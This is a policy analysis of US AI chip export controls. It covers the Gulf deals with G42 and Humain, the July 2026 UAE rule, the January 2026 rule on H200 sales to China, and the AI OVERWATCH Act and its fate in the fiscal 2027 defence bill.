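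*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The law firm Pillsbury, writing about a later GAO decision on the non-enforcement policy, considered the rule still legally in effect. BIS had stopped applying the rule's published limits on the Gulf without replacing them. Chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under older rules, so officials would decide case by case what to allow.

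### The May 2025 announcements

President Trump then travelled to the Gulf and announced AI agreements with both countries. The largest project was an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, estimates that a gigawatt can run roughly 500,000 chips, so the full campus could run about 2.5 million.

Under a preliminary deal, the UAE could buy half a million top-end Nvidia chips a year, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* describes the commitment as running through 2027.

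G42's share for one year would have been 100,000 chips, twice the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the whole country. G42 might have qualified for a larger allowance under the old rule, but only after meeting published limits and strict security requirements.

The public learned the headline numbers but not the terms of the agreements. BIS used the May 2025 framework with the UAE to justify its July 2026 rule, but in August 2026 two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee were still asking the Commerce Secretary for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion.

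### The November 2025 approvals

The first authorisations took another six months. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that "both companies" were receiving approvals to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. This most naturally means 35,000 each, which is how Bloomberg reported it in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Reuters, in a story carried by Business Recorder, valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion.

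These quantities were small compared with what the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000. Each approval covered enough chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), or about 70 megawatts at the Middle East Institute's rate.

Commerce said the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still unsettled when it announced the approvals.

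In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's Mohammed Soliman, who supports the deals, asked Commerce to publish the requirements. He wanted common standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, partly so that American companies would know what they had to build. Commerce does not appear to have published them since, and neither the July 2026 rule nor its press release includes them.

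The statement also gave no sign of the disagreement inside the government. Licences for companies like G42 were contentious, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report. Just Security writes that the State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Commerce, by contrast, reportedly held back approval until it had pressed the UAE to honour its promises to invest in the United States.

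This evidence is much thinner than what GAO collected on the Russia agreement. Reporters and analysts established that officials disagreed, but not which agencies objected to which licence, what intelligence they cited or how officials resolved the dispute. Nothing in the published statement shows that anyone objected.

Deliveries were slow. Humain received some chips in December 2025. G42 had received only a "first batch", of unknown size, by July 2026.

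### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS announced a new rule for the UAE on 10 July 2026, which took effect the same day and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. It removed the UAE from the country groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns and moved it into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly NATO countries and other close allies. The UAE is the only member that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to Freifeld. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

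Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) warned that press coverage had exaggerated the change. The new status would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept that requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients. The table sets out the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The last column covers a separate exception for certain military, satellite and dual-use goods.

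| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Exception for other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence, with favourable review | No |
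| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips the UAE government and G42 can buy, and it attaches no new security conditions. For chips, this partly supports Just Security's statement that the two now had "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. But the exemption is narrower than some critics suggested. G42's exemption is temporary, and other restrictions still apply, such as those on prohibited end users. An Emirati company that is not on the list still needs a licence.

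The rule also does not preserve the four-to-one split between American companies and G42 that the governments reportedly agreed to in May 2025. The unpublished framework may still require that split.

The Emirati armed forces are among the approved recipients. A 123 agreement bars military use, but such a ban would have made no sense here because BIS was deliberately helping a military partner. An assessment of the UAE deal would therefore have to cover more than whether the chips would stay in civilian use.

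Companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally have a say in export licences, or the intelligence agencies. Listed companies will also have fewer mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in American businesses, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

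A former Commerce official told Reuters that the new system left no room for debate within the administration. This is largely right for companies already on the list. An official worried about G42's customers could previously object to a licence application, but applications are no longer required.

### What BIS wrote about the risks

BIS explained the change in two paragraphs of background. The first describes the UAE's trade with and investment in the United States, and its help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. The second covers diversion, the movement of exported goods to unauthorised users or uses.

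On diversion, BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade. It said it keeps an export control officer in the country and works with the authorities to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the UAE's position as a trading hub. BIS gave no figures on inspections, seizures or past diversions from the UAE. It also did not explain what had changed since the previous November, when it authorised chips for G42 under special security requirements.

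Neither paragraph mentions China, although Chinese access was the main reason the G42 licences had been contentious. BIS also did not discuss remote access (the use of chips in another country over a network) or the theft of model weights. The exemption applies only when every end user is on the approved list. The rule refers to an existing definition of "end user", and BIS did not explain whether that definition covers a customer who rents G42's chips from abroad.

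BIS estimated that the rule would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The notice classes the rule as "not significant" for White House regulatory review. BIS did not have to invite public comments, because export control law exempts such rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE is committed to preventing diversion and misuse of American technology and has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. These commitments are useful, but neither document shows how the United States would check that the UAE was keeping them.

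BIS's limited staffing is a reason for caution. On the day the rule was published, the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. He described an indictment over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. He did not mention the UAE, where his agency had just stopped reviewing every chip shipment to the largest buyers.

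### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the deals argue that the United States and its partners will need a lot of computing power. Soliman calls the rivalry with China a "compute marathon", in which the side with more chips can build better models and put them to more uses. On this view, the United States should add data centres abroad as well as at home, and the Gulf has the energy and money to build them. American companies could also use the Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa.

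*How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published by Lawfare, puts more weight on American bargaining power. Only the United States can supply the best chips in large numbers, because controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese firms can produce. It therefore recommends asking the Gulf states to restrict investment in Chinese AI, replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, and match American spending in the Gulf with their own spending in the United States. Gulf money might also pay for American-run data centres in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 have planned in Kenya.

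The Emirati side presents the deals as part of a partnership. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. After the July rule was issued, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the rule would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he considered inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

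The argument about capacity is strong if American companies run most of the data centres and choose their customers, but weaker for G42's share. Chips in Abu Dhabi add to the American side's computing power only if Chinese companies can't rent them, so the argument depends on controls over remote access that the government has never published.

The bargaining argument also supports the November approvals better than the July rule, because BIS can withhold a licence each time a company wants more chips. The UAE reaffirmed its investment promises, and Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. But Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The United States still has some leverage, because it can decline to renew G42's exemption.

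### China, lost oversight and the war

The worry about China predates both administrations' rules. Critics have alleged that G42 has links to China's military and intelligence services. In 2024, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. But according to Lawfare, control of those stakes passed to another investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who is also in charge of G42. The sale may therefore have separated G42 from the Chinese companies without ending his financial interest in them.

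Saudi Arabia has similar connections. The venture capital arm of its state oil company joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Huawei's cloud business has been helping the government build a data platform. These ties are a reason an official might want to know who a Gulf data centre's customers are, though they do not show that either country has passed on American chips or let Chinese companies use them without permission.

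Just Security argued that the July rule made this harder. The export licences had required limits on Chinese remote access, and companies that no longer need licences no longer have to accept those limits. It also expected model weights to be less well protected, because the US government now has less legal authority and can see less of what happens in Gulf data centres. This is plausible but hard to verify while the original conditions remain secret. American companies have their own reasons to protect their models, though, and G42 may keep some safeguards to avoid losing its exemption.

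The war with Iran added a more immediate danger. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the conflict, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the large campus in Abu Dhabi. When Just Security published its analysis in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

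The war may also have weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Before it began, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the two years typical in the United States. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that returns would probably fall below those in the United States if construction took six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rose by 10 per cent, and war insurance cost 0.5 per cent of capital spending each year. Satellite images nevertheless suggested that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing.

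### The Trump family's business links

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's sons had co-founded, according to a letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake a year later. The letter cites reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal.

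MGX, which the July rule singles out for favourable review, had a business link to World Liberty too. It used the company's stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the rule corrupt and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the decision.

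That is true, but a published rule would be unlikely to record such an influence. The decision also has other possible explanations, including the UAE's support in the war and the administration's wish to sell American technology. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, faced questions from Democrats about the stake earlier in 2026 and called the UAE an "incredibly important partner", according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A written record of who recommended the change, and why, would help distinguish between these explanations.

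### Since the July rule

Two Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks (the party's senior member on the House Foreign Affairs Committee), wrote to Lutnick on 19 August 2026 to ask whether State, Energy and Defense had approved the UAE's new status. They requested the intelligence assessments and any record of the agencies' agreement or dissent. They also asked how the UAE had changed its conduct, particularly towards China, to persuade Commerce that the risk had fallen.

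They asked for a reply by 2 September. According to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, Kessler had told the committee in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the Trump family, but he did not answer for Lutnick.

In October, G42 signed initial agreements to explore building AI infrastructure in Greece (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*). The July rule covers only chips going to or within the UAE, but BIS does not currently enforce the worldwide licence requirement for countries such as Greece, so G42 could probably also equip a data centre there without a licence.

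G42's exemption in the UAE will lapse on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues another notice. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then, but did not define the phrase. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Saudi Arabia received no exemption in the July rule, and Humain still needs a licence for its chips.

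## Nvidia chips for China and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The Commerce Department never published the security conditions it attached to its chip approvals for the Gulf, but on 15 January 2026 BIS issued a rule listing what an exporter must show before selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese customers. The administration had announced the policy a month earlier, and members of Congress had already responded by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would require BIS to justify each such sale to two committees before approving it. This justification would resemble an NPAS, but Congress would receive it only for exports to adversaries.

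### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously presumed that it would refuse to license chips this powerful for China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the limits. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again a few months later, and in December said it would permit the much more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) attributes the theory behind this change to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give Washington leverage, than to push China into building its own. The Treasury would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

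Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the exporter provides certifications and supporting evidence on these points:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and the chips for China will not take up factory capacity needed for American orders.
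- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no prohibited user will have remote access to them.
- The Chinese buyer has procedures for checking who its customers are, which the exporter must describe to BIS.
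- The exporter has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- The buyer keeps the chips physically secure.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country.

BIS opened this route only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad, or when the chips would reach China from a third country. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get an H200 licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. The testing requirement may partly explain these limits, since the laboratory must test the chips in the United States.

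The 50 per cent cap is cumulative. It limits the total processing performance exported to China to half the total shipped to American customers since the chip first went on sale to them. Khawam writes that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies American shipments of about 1.8 million. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so the allowed exports equal about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Imports at the cap could therefore triple China's new supply for the year. Khawam adds that the allowed exports would be enough to train models as good as or better than the best American ones at the time.

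The cap also rises with American sales, and it does not count chips that China makes itself or obtains by smuggling. It therefore only partly serves BIS's stated aim of keeping China's computing capabilities below those of the United States.

### Evidence from the seller

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that want the sale to go ahead. The exporter counts its own shipments, vouches for its own supply, and gets the customer-screening procedures and the names of remote users from the Chinese buyer. It must also confirm that no military user will have remote access, although that depends on how someone else runs a data centre in China.

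The testing laboratory is more independent. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. It checks only whether the chips perform as the exporter described, and it may test only a sample. This should catch an exporter who ships a more powerful chip labelled as an H200, but it doesn't show who will use the chips or for what.

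BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications. Officials from other agencies also review the applications and can draw on their own intelligence, but the rule does not require any official to write an assessment. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate almost certainly does not include the time needed to find out who a Chinese cloud company's customers are.

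The results are private because export control law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Outsiders can therefore read the conditions but cannot check whether a particular buyer met them.

Khawam cites two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan and James Sanders, who found "significant verification challenges" because a buyer could redirect chips once they were in China. They also pointed out that the most likely buyers have links to the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists one of these buyers, Tencent, as a Chinese military company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions and said Nvidia "must live with" them.

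There has been little chance to see who was right. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, then later gave some of them conditional approval. American conditions also delayed shipments. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

### The chips and countries in the bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in the U.S. House as H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, with four other senators on 30 April 2026.

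Both bills cover data-centre chips that already need a licence, as well as similar products. They also set their own limits, including a total processing performance of 4,800 and a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers the H20, which moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

The House bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro as "countries of concern". The Senate bill drops Venezuela but lets the Secretary of State add any other country under a US arms embargo. Both bills also cover companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of these countries, wherever they want to use the chips. They would therefore cover a Chinese-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi but not the Emirati company G42.

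BIS would have to cancel every existing licence for these buyers and refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy. The strategy must address Sacks's theory by determining whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor industry leader, told state media in January that imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. His statement is some evidence against the theory, but he would have reason to say this whatever China planned to do.

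The Director of National Intelligence makes that assessment under the House bill, while the Senate bill includes it in a document that the Commerce Secretary submits with other departments, "in coordination with" the Director. The Senate bill would make Commerce responsible for assessing whether its own policy was working.

### What BIS would certify to Congress

At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It would identify the quantity and type of chips, the end user and all the licence conditions. Under the House bill, BIS would also certify three things:

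1. There are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly.
2. The sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, and there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand.
3. The sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

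BIS must attach the analysis behind each certification. If the country has a policy of combining its civil and military industries, or a law that requires people to help its security services, BIS must explain how the licence conditions deal with the threat this poses. It must also provide a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, including world market share. The Director of National Intelligence may add an alternative assessment.

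The Senate bill would go further by requiring BIS to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports or will support such capabilities. BIS would also have to certify that the sale will not harm the defence industry, American technology leadership or national security in general.

These standards are much stricter than those in the January rule, which requires an exporter to exclude prohibited users and military uses. Under the bill, a Chinese cloud company that served the police or a state intelligence agency would be ineligible even if it never dealt with the armed forces. BIS probably could not truthfully make that certification for many large Chinese technology companies.

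The certification on computing power is harder to interpret. A strict reading could rule out almost every sale, because chips installed in China narrow the American lead unless China would have had the same computing power anyway, but a loose reading would permit almost any sale, because no single licence changes the national total by much. The bill does not require BIS to add licences together, so BIS could approve 900,000 chips through twenty licences and describe the effect of each as negligible.

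The certifications' effect would depend on the officials signing them. A similar condition held up nuclear exports to China until 1998. But an administration that wants a sale might sign quickly and leave critics to dispute the attached analysis.

### Thirty days to object

Under the House bill, BIS could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. The resolution would move through the Senate under the expedited procedure for arms sales. In the House, once a committee had reported the resolution, a motion to take it up would have priority. Unlike section 123, the bill does not require hearings, and it sets no deadline for the House committee to act.

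Even with these procedures, 30 days is very short. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the President could wait ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it. Congress would then have to override the veto in the remaining time. Opponents of 123 agreements have found even the 90 days allowed for those too short.

The Senate bill keeps the waiting period but does not provide for a joint resolution. Congress could still pass an ordinary law, but opponents would have no special way to force a vote on one. On 27 June 2026 Mast drafted a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the House defence bill. It combines most of the Senate text with the joint resolution but omits the priority procedures, which made the resolution useful.

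| | H.R. 6875 | S. 4456 | Mast's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips above the H200's level | Licence possible after review | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes, with priority procedures | No | Yes, without priority procedures |
| Assessment of Chinese chipmaking | By the Director of National Intelligence | By Commerce and other departments | By Commerce and other departments |

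The ban on more powerful chips first appeared in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 21 January. It covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. It also covers many weaker data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia cannot design another product to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20. Members who wanted to stop these exports therefore chose to take the decision away from BIS rather than rely on certification or review.

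### An exemption for American cloud companies

The bill would make exports to the rest of the world easier. BIS would designate "trusted United States persons", probably including large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They could send chips abroad without a licence as long as they or their subsidiaries owned and controlled the chips. The House bill allows this for any destination outside the countries of concern, while the Senate bill and Mast's amendment also exclude other countries under a US arms embargo.

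To qualify, a company would need standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access. It could not place most of its computing power outside the United States, and investors from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of it. It would also have to undergo annual audits or formally attest that it complied.

These limits are looser than those in the AI Diffusion Rule, because the bill lacks that rule's 7 per cent limit for a single country. Unless BIS wrote stricter standards, an American company could in principle put almost half of its computing power in the UAE without BIS having to notify Congress.

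Supporters see this as a way to keep friendly countries on American technology. Unlike BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE, the exemption requires the chips to stay under American ownership and the company to meet published standards. But those standards apply only to the company, and nobody would have to assess the host country's ties to China, its export controls or what its government could demand from a data centre on its territory.

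### The comparison with arms sales

Mast said the bill would let Congress oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). Congress has reviewed large arms sales since 1976 under the Arms Export Control Act. The government must notify Congress 30 days in advance, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies.

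A notice for a government-to-government sale names the buyer, the weapons, the price, the contractor and the American military service making the offer. It must identify any sensitive technology and justify selling it, in a classified section if necessary. If either foreign affairs committee asks, the President must also explain why the buyer needs the weapons and how the sale would affect the regional military balance and the risk of an arms race. The unclassified text appears in the Federal Register.

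The chip certification would give the two committees more analysis from the start than an arms-sale notice does, but the notice gives the public more information. Khawam writes that arms-sale notices make decisions public so that journalists and voters can debate them, and that the AI OVERWATCH Act adapts this model to chips. But none of the three texts requires BIS to publish anything, and Mast's amendment limits what a joint resolution may reveal about a licence to the quantity and type of chips and the name of the end user. The public might therefore learn of a licence only if a member of Congress formally objected to it.

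The buyers also differ, since the United States sells arms mostly to allies and partners and not to China. The law on arms sales lets Congress examine a friendly government's request before approval, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would not do the same for chips. For example, a large sale of missiles to the UAE would still go to Congress, but a much more expensive shipment of chips to the same government would not.

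Congress also has more influence over arms sales than the formal procedure suggests. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval but have never blocked a sale with one. Their influence comes mainly from an earlier, confidential stage that usually lasts 20 to 40 days. During this stage, committee staff can ask for classified briefings, and a senior member can place a "hold", which the State Department generally respects. The administration ignored a hold in February 2025, when it notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

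Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubts that this habit of consultation would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes it. He is probably right about the near future. Without that earlier consultation, the committees would have a month to judge a technical application, with the licensing agency as their main source of information.

### The certification beside an NPAS

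The chip certification would require BIS to judge whether the controls are adequate, a version of State's harder task in an NPAS. BIS would have to show that the safeguards on a sale are verifiable and enforceable, and explain how they deal with the buyer's known links to the state. In some ways this is more demanding than an NPAS, because it applies to every licence and BIS must hand over its underlying analysis.

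The bill has no real equivalent of State's other task, the legal check, because it has no counterpart to the nine criteria. It does not require a licence to include inspections, a right to recover the chips or a ban on passing them on. BIS would choose the conditions and then certify that they were good enough.

The bill also gives the intelligence agencies a smaller role than they have in a nuclear agreement, which comes with a classified annex and an intelligence addendum. For a chip licence, the Director of National Intelligence's alternative assessment is required only "if applicable", and it concerns American leadership in AI rather than whether the buyer works with the Chinese military. The intelligence committees would not automatically receive the papers.

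Remote access is another weak point. The bill's review applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of chips, but not when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia or the UAE under someone else's ownership. The House bill would at least have required the national strategy to discuss remote access, but the Senate bill dropped the word "remote".

The BIS certification would differ from an NPAS most in publication and coverage. An NPAS is unclassified and covers even close allies, while BIS would write its certification only for exports to adversaries and send it to two committees. If the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in force in November 2025, it would not have required any document about the chips for G42 or Humain.

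### Supporters and opponents

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Supporters wanted to keep China short of computing power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the shortage of advanced chips the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said Americans should not solve that problem for China by selling it chips.

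FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) also describes the American lead in chips as critical to national security. American Compass, a conservative group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the bill too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting such sales.

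Nvidia had the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill. Within two days in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it in very similar words. Some had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but nobody has shown who paid for this one. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that described the bill as an assault on presidential authority.

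That constitutional objection is weak. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the President's authority over these exports comes from laws that Congress passed. A joint resolution also goes to the President for signature, so it avoids the problem that the Supreme Court identified in *INS v. Chadha*.

The objections to the policy are more serious. One is that if Chinese companies can manage without American chips, a ban would cost American companies money and help their Chinese rivals. Another is that the bill is too permissive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for banning all AI chip exports to China, because he did not think any set of conditions could be both permissive and enforceable.

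Khawam prefers reviewing sales of the most powerful chips to banning them, because a ban can stay in law long after the reasons for it have changed. Review would also let an administration quietly withdraw a proposed sale after hearing objections. But review works well only if officials take those objections seriously, and the sponsors had little reason to expect that they would.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

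Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass measures that might not pass alone. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it as part of the previous year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

The AI OVERWATCH Act got further. Banks secured its inclusion in the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Opposition continued into the autumn. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out provisions that he thought would harm the American chip industry.

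On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip measures. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Faisal says the first would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and the second would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

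The tracking measure would address a weakness in the January rule by providing evidence that does not depend on what a Chinese buyer says about itself. A related U.S. House of Representatives (2026) amendment would have required exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether they had been diverted to a prohibited destination. Such a mechanism might show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that a Chinese user was renting it in Malaysia.

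Scott gave his approval shortly before a televised hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks suggested at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support legislation that Nvidia had lobbied against. The same week, Nvidia announced it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that could track its chips for government audits.

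The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text runs to more than 4,000 pages, would tighten limits on China's access to AI chips, and could go to a House vote that week.

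The deal that Faisal reported four days earlier would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The Senate bill's ban had no expiry date, and BIS could not have changed the ban's technical limits until two years after the administration submitted the strategy. The deal also covered Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which earlier versions of the bill had left out.

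Congress would still have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so some form of review appears to have survived the negotiations. Faisal does not say whether BIS would still have to certify each sale and hand over its analysis. Without those requirements, the committees would review licences without a written government assessment of the buyer.

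## What an assessment of a large chip deal would contain

An AI chip export assessment would be a published government analysis of who would gain computing power from a large export and how securely they would hold it. It would also cover sales to friendly countries such as the UAE, which Congress would not learn about under any version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. No bill or paper appears to propose such an assessment under that or a similar name.

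Several published proposals contain parts of such an assessment. The U.S. Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would give two committees certifications and the analysis behind them. The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, a U.S. House bill drafted by the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would have Commerce review each sale to China with State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce would then report to Congress on the chip, the recipient, the intended use and its analysis of six factors. The sale could go ahead only if Congress passed a law approving it. Both bills cover only exports to adversaries, and neither requires the government to publish what it sends to Congress.

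The closest thing to a template for the Gulf is *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that observers should look at the number of chips, the main beneficiaries, the security measures and the partner's concessions. They offered this list as a guide for judging deals, not as a legal requirement.

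### The questions and their origins

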